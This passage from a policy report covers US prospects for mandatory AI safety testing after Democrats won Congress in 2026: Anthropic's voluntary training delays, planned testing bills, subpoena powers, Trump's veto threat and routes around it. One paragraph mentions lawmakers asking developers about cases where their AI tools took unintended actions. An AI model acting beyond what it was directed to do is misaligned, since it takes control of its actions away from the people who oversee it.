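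Anthropic's conduct can support either view of its motives. It has delayed training its next model from November to January, and after training a model it waits 14 days before letting that model do research on improving future ones. A company seeking only an advantage over competitors would have little reason to do this alone. But the wait Amodei suggests for everyone is four to six times longer than Anthropic's current one. He argues that voluntary restraint cannot be a complete solution because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

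### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). Trahan intends to propose that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

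The new majority can investigate without the president's consent. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and any cases in which their AI tools took unintended actions. Democrats were then in the minority and could not compel answers. From January, committee chairs can issue subpoenas and make executives testify under oath, which could reveal test results that no federal law requires companies to publish.

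A testing law is much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican support there before a bill reaches the president. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted.

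Observers disagree about the chances of legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto whatever Congress passed and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override him was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought legislation was more likely than people expect, especially after a crisis.

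Because Trump can veto a bill, Democrats who want a federal testing duty might have to accept some of the preemption he wants. If theduty were weak and the preemption broad, developers could end up with fewer testing obligations than they now have under state law. Democrats can also refuse to pass preemption on its own. In July 2025, the Republican-majority Senate voted 99–1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

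Mills suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into one of the bills that Congress has to pass each year. An AI law has passed over Trump's veto this way before. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him, 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which required NIST to develop its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A testing duty would attract more opposition than that provision did, and its opponents could try to remove it before the final vote.

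A veto override would also leave Trump's appointees to enforce a law he had opposed. Congress could reduce the risk of weak enforcement by writing the testing duty into the statute, so that it applied without an agency rule, and by letting state attorneys general sue developers that ignored it.
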